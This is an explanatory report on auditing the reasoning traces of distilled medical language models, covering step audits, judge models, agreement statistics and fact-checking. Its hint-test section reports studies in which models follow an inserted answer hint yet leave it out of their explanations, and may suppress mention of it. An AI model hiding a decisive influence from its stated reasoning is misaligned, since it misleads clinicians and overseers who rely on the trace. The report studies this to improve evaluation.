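The arithmetic is much the same as for an exclusion. If a finding occurs in 80% of patients with disease A and 10% of those with disease B, its presence multiplies the odds of A over B by 8. If it occurs in 80% of both, the odds don't change, so the finding doesn't support the diagnosis chosen in the trace, even if it is reported accurately. In this man's case, the stiff neck and the vomiting fit both meningitis and a hemorrhage. The suddenness of the headache points more toward a hemorrhage, so it should have had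 more weight in the trace than the two shared findings.

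## What right answers, cautious wording and agreement tell a reader

Few clinicians have time to check every step of a reasoning trace against published studies, so many will look for quicker signs that the reasoning is sound, such as a right answer, suitably cautious wording, or a second model that agrees. Each of these is some evidence of sound reasoning, but usually weaker evidence than a reader would expect.

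### Right answers

Jiang and colleagues examined the 784 test questions that both the base and the distilled student answered correctly in the audited trace. Even on these questions, the judge found errors in 22.1% of the base student's steps and 37.5% of the distilled student's. When error rates were averaged by question, the increase was 12.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 14.1). The base student's traces averaged 6.2 correct and 1.8 erroneous steps, while the distilled student's averaged 3.8 correct and 2.3 erroneous steps.

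A right answer suggests that a trace contains fewer false steps, but it may still contain many. The distilled student's step-error rate was 74.8% on the 207 questions that both students got wrong, compared with 40.5% across all 943 traces where it reached the right option. Part of that difference is automatic, because a step that concludes "the answer is B" is false whenever B is wrong. The 40.5% is still higher than the base student's rate of 30.6% across all its traces, including those with wrong answers. A developer who keeps only the traces with right answers therefore discards the worst ones but still trains the next model on many false steps.

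Clinicians can rarely use this sign, because they don't yet know whether the answer is right. They can only see whether it matches their own first impression. A match is weaker evidence, because the same prominent finding may have led both the clinician and the model to the wrong answer.

The best-known figures on right answers with bad reasoning come from a study of rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints. *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used records of 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. It reported that the best model predicted the diagnosis about 95% of the time, but specialists found nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. Ferdinan and colleagues cite these figures.

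Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Since 85% of the patients had rheumatoid arthritis, a program that gave everyone this diagnosis would have been right 85% of the time. The specialists rated explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. Maharana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four configurations each, and the specialists rated one to four of the ten explanations correct per configuration. On average, 30% were rated correct, so the 68% probably includes explanations with only minor flaws. About half of Gemini's explanations had a major flaw.

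In a later, larger test by the same group, *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), three rheumatology clinicians rated six models' explanations for 50 new patients. The most accurate model, at 82%, was DeepSeek R1 70B, whose size identifies it as a distilled version of the 671-billion-parameter original. It gave 28 correct explanations out of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 36, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10, and QwQ, an open reasoning model, gave 6, so ranking the models by accuracy would not have identified the one with the best explanations. The 82% accuracy is again unimpressive, because 84% of the patients in the full dataset had the disease.

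### Why diagnosis and reasoning scores can rise together

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It tested ten leading models on 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, for which panels of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis. A jury of three language models scored each model's diagnosis and its reasoning from 1 to 5. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean they ranked the cases identically, and they never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this rules out superficial pattern matching.

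The correlation is compatible with the step audit because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. If every reasoning score fell by one point, the correlation would still be 0.85. In Jiang and colleagues' data, too, both student models made far fewer step errors when their answers were right. A model's better answers can go with better reasoning even if distillation makes its reasoning worse overall.

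The two studies also scored different things. Bassett and colleagues gave each explanation a single score for how well its main argument matched the specialists' reasoning. A seven-step explanation with the right main argument and two false side remarks could score 5 out of 5, although its step-error rate would be 29%.

In one of the paper's examples, a specialist panel gave 5 out of 5 to a model's explanation of a stroke that included the remark that CT images, "particularly with contrast", would help rule out bleeding. Doctors normally look for fresh bleeding on a scan without contrast, because contrast also shows up bright and can hide it. The diagnosis and the main argument were right, but a step-by-step audit could reasonably count that remark as an error.

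The jury's judgment of the diagnosis may also have influenced its judgment of the reasoning. Its reasoning scores correlated more closely with its own diagnosis scores (0.85) than with the specialists' reasoning scores (0.66). This comparison is only suggestive, because the specialists' scores were inconsistent, with a correlation of just 0.31 between two panels' reasoning scores. But the jury didn't see the patients' records, so it could not have detected a misquoted test result. A model that recognized a disease from a familiar pattern and then wrote textbook support for it would score well on both diagnosis and reasoning, so the correlation does not rule out pattern matching.

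### Cautious wording

Words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggests" help a reader find the weak steps within a trace. Jiang and colleagues found that the judge marked steps with such words as wrong more often than other steps, by 24.6 percentage points in the base student's traces and 23.1 in the distilled student's. A reader who has time to check only a few steps can sensibly start with those that contain these words.

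Hedging is much less useful for judging the trace as a whole. The overall amount of hedging hardly changed with distillation, from 0.40 to 0.42, while the step-error rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. If 0.40 and 0.42 are the shares of steps that contain a hedge, the error rates are roughly as follows.

| | Steps with a hedge | Steps without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Base student | 45% | 21% |
| Distilled student | 64% | 41% |

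The distilled student's unhedged steps were therefore almost as likely to be wrong as the base student's hedged steps. This comparison changes little with the share of steps that are hedged. On these figures, a reader who checked only the hedged steps would miss about 47% of the distilled student's errors.

Someone who has learned how far to trust one model's "probably" can't assume that it means the same in another model, or in an updated version of that model. Readers can't detect the difference from the student's confidence in its answers either, because that confidence became better calibrated during the same training.

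Jiang and colleagues considered whether distillation had damaged the student's ability to hedge. In the base student, they found a pattern of internal activity that largely controls the use of cautious words. Removing it cut the probability of such a word from 0.504 to 0.0017 at points where the model was likely to hedge. Their comparisons of the two students suggest that this mechanism survived distillation, but the amount of hedging did not adjust to the higher error rate.

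The model's internal activity contains some further information about errors. In both student models, a simple classifier trained on that activity rated an erroneous step as riskier than a correct one about 82% of the time. But the activity also shows very clearly whether a step comes early or late in the trace, and late steps contain more errors. The classifier may be relying largely on a step's position, which a reader can see without it.

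### Agreement between runs and between models

Asking a model the same question several times gives some evidence about the answer. The distilled student was right more often by majority vote than when it answered once. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) examined whether agreement is also evidence about the reasoning. It used 150 MedQA questions and six models, including one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model gave an answer and listed up to five clinical concepts that had supported it.

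On average, two models gave the same answer to 81.2% of the questions, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. Two lists of five with one concept in common contain nine distinct concepts, an overlap of 11%, so the average pair shared less than one concept out of five.

The true overlap is probably higher. Bolla and colleagues don't describe a step for merging synonyms, so "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" could count as two concepts. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question ten times, its explanations scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, but its lists of concepts overlapped by only 13%. It probably gave many of the same reasons in different words.

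Agreement on the answer can also be misleading. MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma-27B gave the same answer to 94% of the questions, or about 141 of 150. MiniMax answered only 128 correctly, so the two models must have agreed on a wrong answer at least about 13 times, which is more than half of MiniMax's 22 mistakes. Some of these mistakes may come from faulty questions of the kind that Liu and colleagues found in MedQA. If the questions were sound, a clinician who used MedGemma as a second opinion on MiniMax would have missed most of MiniMax's errors.

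Models agree much less on harder and more open tasks. *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, compared several models' lists of the five most likely diagnoses for each patient. Two lists overlapped by 18% on average, or one or two shared diagnoses out of five. When the models assessed patients' risk of a rare disease, any two followed the same line of reasoning in fewer than a quarter of cases. Such disagreement is a useful warning that a case is unresolved, but agreement is less informative because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

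### Removing the evidence that a trace cites

A trace might contain only true statements and still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't show why the model gave its answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. In an ablation test, they remove a piece of evidence that the trace cites. If the answer stays the same, it apparently did not depend on that evidence.

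In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, which stronger models have since superseded. The models answered 100 MedQA questions in up to five steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. Bolla and colleagues removed the concepts their models had listed, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

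The main objection to this kind of test is that medical cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question in Afolabi and colleagues' paper describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells. Together these indicate Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. Without the silver hair, the other findings still indicate the same disease, so a model that had relied on the hair would probably give the same answer. If any two of the four findings were enough for the model, removing them one at a time would never change its answer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

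Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the evidence matters. Removing several related findings together would be a fairer test.

Redundant clues might also explain a surprising result from Bolla and colleagues, who found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Questions that models get right often have plenty of clues, so losing one makes little difference. A small change to a question that the model finds hard can alter its answer. Bolla and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterward.

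Ablation can also exaggerate how much the evidence matters, because some models change their answers easily. For comparison, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its clinical content.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
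| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For GLM, OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, removing a concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because rewording alters more of the text than deleting a phrase, and GPT-4o-mini may have changed some details by mistake. Still, many of the changes that Bolla and colleagues attribute to a missing concept could be due to instability.

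The distilled DeepSeek model had the highest share of concepts that mattered. Removing a concept changed its answer more often than rewording did, by 19 points, the widest margin of any model tested. These results give no sign that distillation makes a trace less faithful, but testing one distilled model without its undistilled version isn't enough to be sure.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blacking out evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. For ChatGPT, the first rate is based on only 8 questions and the second on 92. All three models were slightly less accurate overall when evidence was missing, so the difference in rates is poor evidence that the quoted findings were useless to them.

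The models in both studies may therefore have used much more of the cited evidence than 10% or 23%, but a reader can't tell which parts from the trace alone.

### Adding a hint

A hint test avoids the problem of redundant clues because the researchers add a known influence, the hint. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the trace, the trace is missing a decisive reason.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the same 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, Gemini chose the hinted option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions using set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

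A line that claims to give the correct answer is a much stronger influence than most of what medical notes contain, and a model could reasonably treat it as information from the user. The test therefore doesn't show how often traces leave out decisive reasons in ordinary use. But medical notes do contain suggestions, such as a referral letter that says "probably reflux", and a reader can't conclude that the letter had no effect just because the trace doesn't mention it.

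Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and hidden data about the question. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Young lists none of the 12 as distilled, so these figures may not apply to distilled medical models.

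In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' long deliberations but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are summaries and leave out many things. Either way, a clinician whose software shows only the final explanation is less likely to learn what influenced the answer.

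### Answers chosen in advance

If a model picks its answer first and then writes a justification, the trace is a poor guide to its reasons. When Jiang and colleagues cut traces short in the test described earlier, the distilled student was less committed to its final option at the start than the base student was. The test therefore gave no sign that distillation had taught the student to justify answers it had already picked.

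The test tracked whichever option the student eventually chose, so it measured when the student settled on an answer, not whether the answer was right. The researchers counted the choice as settled once that option stayed at least 50 percentage points ahead of the next. Even by this strict standard, the choice settled early, so the test rules out only the simplest version of after-the-fact justification. The early steps may have helped determine the answer, while many of the later ones only justified it.

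The distilled student may also have seemed less committed at the start because it had no practice at giving a letter immediately. Its training text always put the reasoning before the answer, and this alone could have lowered its confidence. The test can't show which words moved the student toward its answer. A sound point of physiology and an unsupported "this suggests D" could have had the same effect.

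These results are compatible with those of the ablation tests, because a student can be influenced by the text it has already written even if no single finding in the question is essential to its answer.

### How much the signs add up to

The previous section's method of multiplying odds can be applied to the two signs with measured error rates, a right answer and the absence of a hedge. The main judge found an error in about 50% of the distilled student's steps. If the answer is right, this falls to about 40%. If the step also contains no hedge, it falls to about 31%, assuming the signs are independent. Starting from the clinical experts' more lenient estimate of 36%, the same calculation gives about 20%. The signs probably overlap, which would make both results too low.

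So even a confident step in a trace with the right answer would be wrong between a fifth and a third of the time. Agreement between models can't be included in this calculation, because none of these studies measured whether steps are more accurate when models agree. For now, a clinician can treat agreement as modest support for the answer, but it is no reason to skip checking a step that would change the patient's care.

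## How to audit a model's reasoning with clinicians and judge models

A hospital or developer that wants to know how often a model's reasoning is wrong has to check the individual steps, because right answers, cautious wording and agreement between models are weak evidence that each step is correct. Jiang and colleagues have published the protocol and code for their step audit, which a team can adapt. The method needs only the text the model produces, so a hospital can also use it to check a product before buying it.

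### Choosing cases and traces

The cases should resemble those that clinicians will bring to the model. A model meant for emergency triage, for example, needs an audit on triage notes, with their abbreviations and gaps. Exam questions are convenient because they come with an answer key, but *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites evidence that correct exam answers only weakly predict correct answers on real cases, where the ranking of models can reverse. (This is not the Jiang group that audited the distilled student.)

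Published cases may also have been in a model's training data. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, avoided this by writing 500 new cases, and at least two other physicians reviewed each one. A hospital can save much of that work by using its own recent de-identified records, though someone still has to establish the correct diagnosis. Duplicates also need to be removed so that no case counts twice, as Jiang and colleagues did with ten repeated questions in one public test set.

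Before anyone runs the model, a clinician should write down what was known in each case when the decision was made, which diagnoses would be acceptable, and which dangerous ones the trace must not miss. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends fixing these criteria in advance. Otherwise, the team may lower its standard because a trace is fluent.

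The team then generates traces with the product's prompt and settings, and audits the text that clinicians will see. Always taking the first trace for each case, as Jiang and colleagues did, keeps the team from picking good or bad ones. Traces that reach a wrong answer should stay in, because clinicians will read those too. If the budget is limited, new cases are usually more useful than extra traces of the same case, since a model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

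### Splitting traces and defining an error

Jiang and colleagues' program split traces into steps at numbered lines or paragraphs, dropped very short items, kept at most 12 steps and cut each step off at 800 characters. Those limits suit traces of seven to nine steps. If a model's reasoning ran to thousands of tokens, they would discard most of the trace, including the later part, where errors were most common in this study.

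Shorter pieces make it easier to locate an error precisely, but they need more labels and can lose their context. For example, "This makes it unlikely" means little without the sentence before it. Splitting the same traces at sentence boundaries instead roughly doubled the base student's error rate, so the team has to choose one rule for splitting traces in advance and apply it to every model.

The labelling rule has to define what counts as an error. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, a single false claim or false exclusion is enough, and the labeller can answer "uncertain". Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo advise separating items that nobody can judge from items to which the criterion does not apply, and recording the reason in each case.

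An error label alone doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong age range from a dangerous drug dose, so a team should also record how serious each error is. In Jiang and colleagues' audit, one expert classed 48 of the distilled student's 53 erroneous steps as medically false or clinically critical, and the other classed 54 of 56 that way. Few of the errors were therefore quibbles, but the category includes both harmless and dangerous falsehoods, which a hospital would want to count separately.

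Labeling the steps of a trace doesn't show which diagnoses the trace left out. To catch those omissions, the team needs yes-or-no questions about each case, such as "Does the trace consider a subarachnoid hemorrhage?" The team should count the most important questions separately, because a single average can hide poor results on them. *A Rubric Landscape* describes a study in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones.

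Trying the rule on 10 to 20 cases will usually expose vague wording. If the team changes the rule, it should relabel everything and then measure agreement on traces that nobody has scored. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about brain scans, one of the two reviewers rescored the sample after the researchers had finalized the rubric, and the published agreement uses the new scores. It may therefore be higher than two reviewers would reach on new material.

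### Setting up the judge model

A judge model makes it affordable to label every step, but its instructions affect the result.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | A persuasive overall argument cannot hide a false step. | It takes one request per step and misses contradictions and omissions. |
| Whole trace at once | The judge can find contradictions, omissions and premature closure. | The overall impression may affect the label for each step. |
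| Answer key shown | The judge can interpret an isolated step more easily. | It may mark down reasonable alternatives. |
| Answer key hidden | The labels are fairer to an early differential. | The judge may assume a wrong diagnosis itself. |
| Instruction to ignore tone | Confident or cautious phrasing has less influence. | The judge may leave more steps unlabelled. |

In their main prompt, Jiang and colleagues gave the judge one reasoning step and the answer key, and told it to act as a senior physician and ignore hedging and confidence. They included four worked examples and asked for a label with a one-sentence explanation. Their prompt is a sensible default for checking factual accuracy. A second pass over the whole trace can then answer the yes-or-no questions about omissions.

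The distilled student's error rate on steps that weigh a diagnosis depended heavily on whether the judge saw the answer key. For these steps, the team should hide the key from the judge or grade a subset both with and without it. Hiding it is especially important when a hospital uses early notes, because a judge that sees the final diagnosis is more likely to penalize a differential that was reasonable at the time.

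The instruction to ignore tone is worth testing in a similar way. With GLM-4-32B as the judge, the distilled student's error rate was 26.0% under an ordinary prompt and 17.3% under a prompt with that instruction. The second prompt also added the worked examples, and the share of steps the judge left unlabelled rose from 56% to 69%, so the lower error rate can't be attributed to the tone instruction alone.

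### How far the result depends on the judge

The distilled student's step-error rate was 50.3% with Kimi-K2.6 as the judge and 17.3% with GLM-4-32B, under the same instructions. GLM labelled traces from only 500 of the questions, but the smaller sample makes little difference, since Kimi's rate on a random 500 was 49.7%.

Much of the difference could come from abstention, when a judge marks a step as uncertain. Kimi abstained on 4% to 9% of steps in the main audit, while the two smaller judges abstained on 52% to 76%. By Kimi's labels, the distilled student's error rate would be 46% if all the uncertain steps were correct and 55% if they were all wrong. By GLM's labels, it would be 5% and 75%. A judge that abstains this often can't supply a usable error rate, so teams should always publish the abstention rate and the resulting range of error rates.

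Agreement between judges also needs care, because two labellers will often agree by chance. Suppose each calls 20% of steps erroneous at random. They will agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 84% of steps and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, the two smaller judges, had a kappa of 0.434 on the 1,411 steps they both labeled. This agreement is moderate, too low to treat their labels as interchangeable. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the steps on which these two judges agreed, the distilled student's error rate was still 9.8 percentage points higher than the base student's.

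Published agreement figures often look better than they are because they include agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that 85% agreement on one general chat benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. In *FaithMed* (2026), two Gemini models agreed on 80% of labels for evidence-based reasoning, with an average kappa of 0.52. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) counted a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. They agreed on factuality in 23 of 30 assessments (77%), but scores picked at random would agree 44% of the time by that definition.

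Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges' errors were correlated and concluded that voting is not a general remedy.

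Testing the judge on known errors is a better use of effort. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such judges, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human experts on ordinary medical concepts (kappa 0.78) but poorly on concepts that researchers had altered (0.24). A distilled model can produce similarly subtle changes, such as "concentrate" for "dilute". The team can take 50 correct steps, reverse one fact in each, and count how many of these errors the judge catches.

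### Having clinicians label a sample

Comparing a judge model's labels with clinicians' labels shows whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. In *BrainTRACE*, two neuroradiologists each spent about an hour checking 60 reasoning steps for critical errors. The judge had no false positives, but it caught only 48% of the errors one reviewer found and 54% of those the other found. These rates are consistent with the judge flagging 15 steps, compared with 31 and 28 for the reviewers. It would then have reported a critical-error rate of 25%, compared with about 50% for the reviewers.

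Kimi-K2.6 was stricter than Jiang and colleagues' experts, especially toward the distilled student, so it also exaggerated the gap between the distilled and base students. Clinicians have to label steps from every model in the comparison because a correction worked out on one model may not suit another.

The experts reviewed 450 steps, 150 each from the base student, the distilled student and the teacher, without seeing the models' names or the judge's labels. A hospital should also shuffle the steps and remove their numbering, because a clinician may learn to recognize a model's format. At the pace of the *BrainTRACE* reviewers, 450 steps would take each clinician seven or eight hours.

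*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reduced the reviewing work by having two oncologists share only some of the items. Each reviewed 125 items, 25 of them shared, so 250 reviews covered 225 items. The small overlap makes it hard to estimate how often the reviewers agree. They agreed on 22 of the 25 shared items (88%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An overlap of around 100 steps would be a reasonable compromise.

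Jiang and colleagues' experts gave the same label to 81.6% of the 450 steps (kappa 0.556) and disagreed on about 83. The team should publish each clinician's error rate and have a third clinician settle the disagreements. A single labeller is not enough. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.709 between a judge model and a human on 355 reasoning steps, but the human was one medical student, so we don't know how a second person would have labelled those steps.

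When the three doctors in Kocaman and colleagues' study repeated their ratings after two weeks, about 17% of the labels changed. Having clinicians rate about 30 steps twice in a hospital's audit would show how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency rather than differing medical opinions.

Narrower questions make labelling more reliable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used yes-or-no criteria written for each case. Its automated grader reached a kappa of 0.861 against the majority of three physicians on 1,296 judgments, while individual physicians averaged 0.810 against their colleagues. The physicians agreed less on whether a response had applied the evidence properly, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69, so this part of an audit needs the most clinician time.

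### How many steps to label

The margin of error for a rate p measured on n independent steps is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 150 steps and an error rate of 36%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 150) = 0.077, or about 8 points either way. The true rate is plausibly between 28% and 44%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 350 steps.

Steps from the same case are not independent, since one mistake about the patient may lead to several related errors. If m steps come from each case, and ρ measures how alike those steps are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With 25 cases, six steps each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is √2 and the margin rises from 8 to 11 points. Taking one step from each of 150 cases avoids this, but clinicians then have to read 150 cases instead of 25.

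Software can calculate the margin without a guess at ρ. It repeatedly draws whole cases at random and recomputes the rate each time. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) did this 10,000 times, keeping all the responses to a question together.

Comparing two models requires checking more reasoning steps than measuring one. If their error rates are 23% and 36%, checking 150 steps from each gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the 13-point difference. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take more than 600 steps from each.

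Clinicians can find more errors per hour if the sample includes extra steps that the judge flagged, but the team must then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 40% of all steps, and clinicians check 75 flagged and 75 unflagged steps. They find errors in 45 of the flagged steps (60%) and 9 of the unflagged ones (12%). The raw error rate is 54/150 = 36%, but the weighted estimate for all steps is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 12% = 31%. Jiang and colleagues weighted their sample this way but left out steps that the judge had marked uncertain. A hospital should include some of those because they may be the hardest.

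### Comparing models and reporting the results

The best comparison is with the same model before distillation, using the same cases, settings, splitting rule and judge, because it shows what the training changed. A hospital that can't obtain the earlier version can compare two candidate products, which will help it choose between them but won't show whether distillation harmed either one.

For each case, the team should subtract one model's error rate from the other's and average the differences. A useful report also includes answer accuracy, the numbers of correct and erroneous steps per trace, the share of steps left unlabelled, serious errors, missed diagnoses and the clinicians' error rates.

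If the judge compares two responses instead of labelling steps, the team should run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. In *When the Judge Changes*, 14.7% of verdicts from the strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed when the order was reversed.

The report should also break the errors down by type of step, so that clinicians know where to look. Jiang and colleagues' expert sample had only 30 steps of each type. With that many, an error rate of 36% has a margin of error of about 17 points, which is precise enough to detect a type with a very high error rate but not to rank all the types. A hospital concerned mainly with how the model rules out diseases would do better to have clinicians label 150 of those steps. Clinicians should also assign the types themselves, because a keyword search can misclassify steps that rule out a disease.

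### What clinical reasoning rubrics add

Medical educators were scoring written reasoning long before language models, so a team may prefer an established rubric to a new labelling rule. Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) is a ten-point scale for doctors' admission notes that covers the summary of the case, the differential diagnosis, and the explanations for the leading and alternative diagnoses. In the study that introduced it, three raters agreed well on its scores (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* describes its use on residents' notes at two American institutions, where clinicians rated the differential and the explanation on three-point scales.

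Reasoning can earn a high R-IDEA score and still be incorrect. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Stephanie Cabral and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents. The median scores were 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the attendings and 8 for the residents, according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024). But MDedge reports that 13.8% of GPT-4's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% of the attendings' and 2.8% of the residents', even though the residents had the lowest scores. Distilled models are good at imitating the form of an expert explanation, so it is risky to evaluate them with R-IDEA alone.

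In CLEVER, Kocaman and colleagues' evaluation method, doctors choose which of two anonymous responses they prefer for factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, or answer "neutral" or "none". For summaries of clinical text, doctors preferred the responses of an 8-billion-parameter medical model for factuality 47% of the time and those of GPT-4o 25%. These preferences don't measure how many false statements either model made. The doctors' factuality ratings in a comparison of the same two models also had almost no reliability (0.08 for a single rater). All four researchers work for John Snow Labs, which built the medical model, so the result needs independent confirmation.

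Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo proposed a much broader rubric in 2026. It scores seven domains from 1 to 5 and separately flags safety-critical errors, which good scores elsewhere cannot cancel. Raters judge a differential by the information available at the time, not by the final diagnosis. But nobody has yet tested whether two clinicians would give the same scores, and the rubric's developers say it cannot replace criteria written for each case.

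| Method | What clinicians judge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Step audit | Whether each step is factually accurate | Omissions and the logic of the whole trace |
| R-IDEA | How well a note presents the case and differential | A count of false statements |
| CLEVER | Which of two whole responses is better | Individual steps and the level of accuracy |
| Proposed 2026 rubric | Seven domains and safety-critical errors | The case-specific criteria, which users must write |

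None of these methods measures faithfulness. For most hospitals, the best combination is a step audit with yes-or-no questions about omissions and a separate flag for dangerous errors. *A Rubric Landscape* also supports yes-or-no items. It cites a study in which they raised agreement between judge models by 0.45 compared with rating scales, though that figure was not corrected for chance.

### Deciding what clinicians see

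The team should set its limits on error rates before it sees the results, and apply them to the upper end of the margin of error. If clinicians find no serious errors in 150 independent steps, the true rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, about 13% of seven-step traces would contain a serious error if errors were independent (1 − 0.98⁷).

A hospital can reasonably show a model's traces if serious errors and missed dangerous diagnoses are rare enough for the intended use and the reasoning is no worse than the undistilled model's. Requiring no errors would rule out almost every model. Even the teacher, at the two experts' low error rates, would make at least one error in roughly 20% to 40% of its traces.

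If most errors are in steps that someone can check, the hospital can show the trace with those checks. The software might put a warning on every ruled-out disease or automatically compare each claim with a guideline. The team then needs a second, smaller audit of the steps that pass, because a check that misses half of the errors may also make readers less careful with those steps.

When serious errors are common and hard to locate, the hospital should withhold the reasoning trace and either show the answer alone or use the undistilled model. The answer still needs its own validation, and without a trace, clinicians have no reasoning to question. The distilled student's answers improved, but experts found errors in about 36% of its steps. Nearly all of its traces would therefore contain at least one error, so clinicians should not be shown them unchecked.

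The decision applies only to the version the team audited. If the model, prompt or patient group changes, the team needs to run another audit, which can reuse the cases and labelling rule from the first.

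## Checking reasoning automatically against guidelines and disease profiles

An audit measures a model's error rate, but it can't show a clinician which sentence of a new trace is wrong. Finding that sentence requires software that checks each trace as the model produces it. Some tools compare single claims with guidelines, and others compare the whole argument with a checklist for each disease. A third kind uses a specially trained model to score each step, and a fourth examines the internal activity of the model being checked. Developers have tested these tools almost entirely on models other than small distilled ones.

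### Checking one claim at a time

Atomic fact-checking splits a text into the smallest claims that make sense on their own and checks each one against a trusted source. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, used GPT-4o for every step:

1. The model answers a question with the help of passages retrieved from medical guidelines.
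2. It splits the answer into single claims, typically about seven.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves the seven most similar guideline passages, and the model labels the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims.

The question also counts as a source, because otherwise the model might reject "the patient is 71" when no guideline mentions this patient. The reader gets a corrected answer with a guideline passage linked to each claim.

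Medically trained reviewers checked the results on four sets of questions.

| Questions | False claims caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the method | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

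The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers adjusted their prompts on those same questions. On the other three sets, the checker missed about half of the false claims. Clinical experts estimated that the distilled student in the step audit made about two errors per trace, so a checker that misses about half would typically leave one of them in place.

The study's headline 80% detection rate for hallucinations comes from MedGemma 27B on the tuning questions. GPT-4o's rates on the other three sets were 38%, 25% and 0%. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of the claims in those sets, so these percentages are based on only a few cases.

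Vladika and colleagues also ran the method with six open models on the 50 tuning questions.
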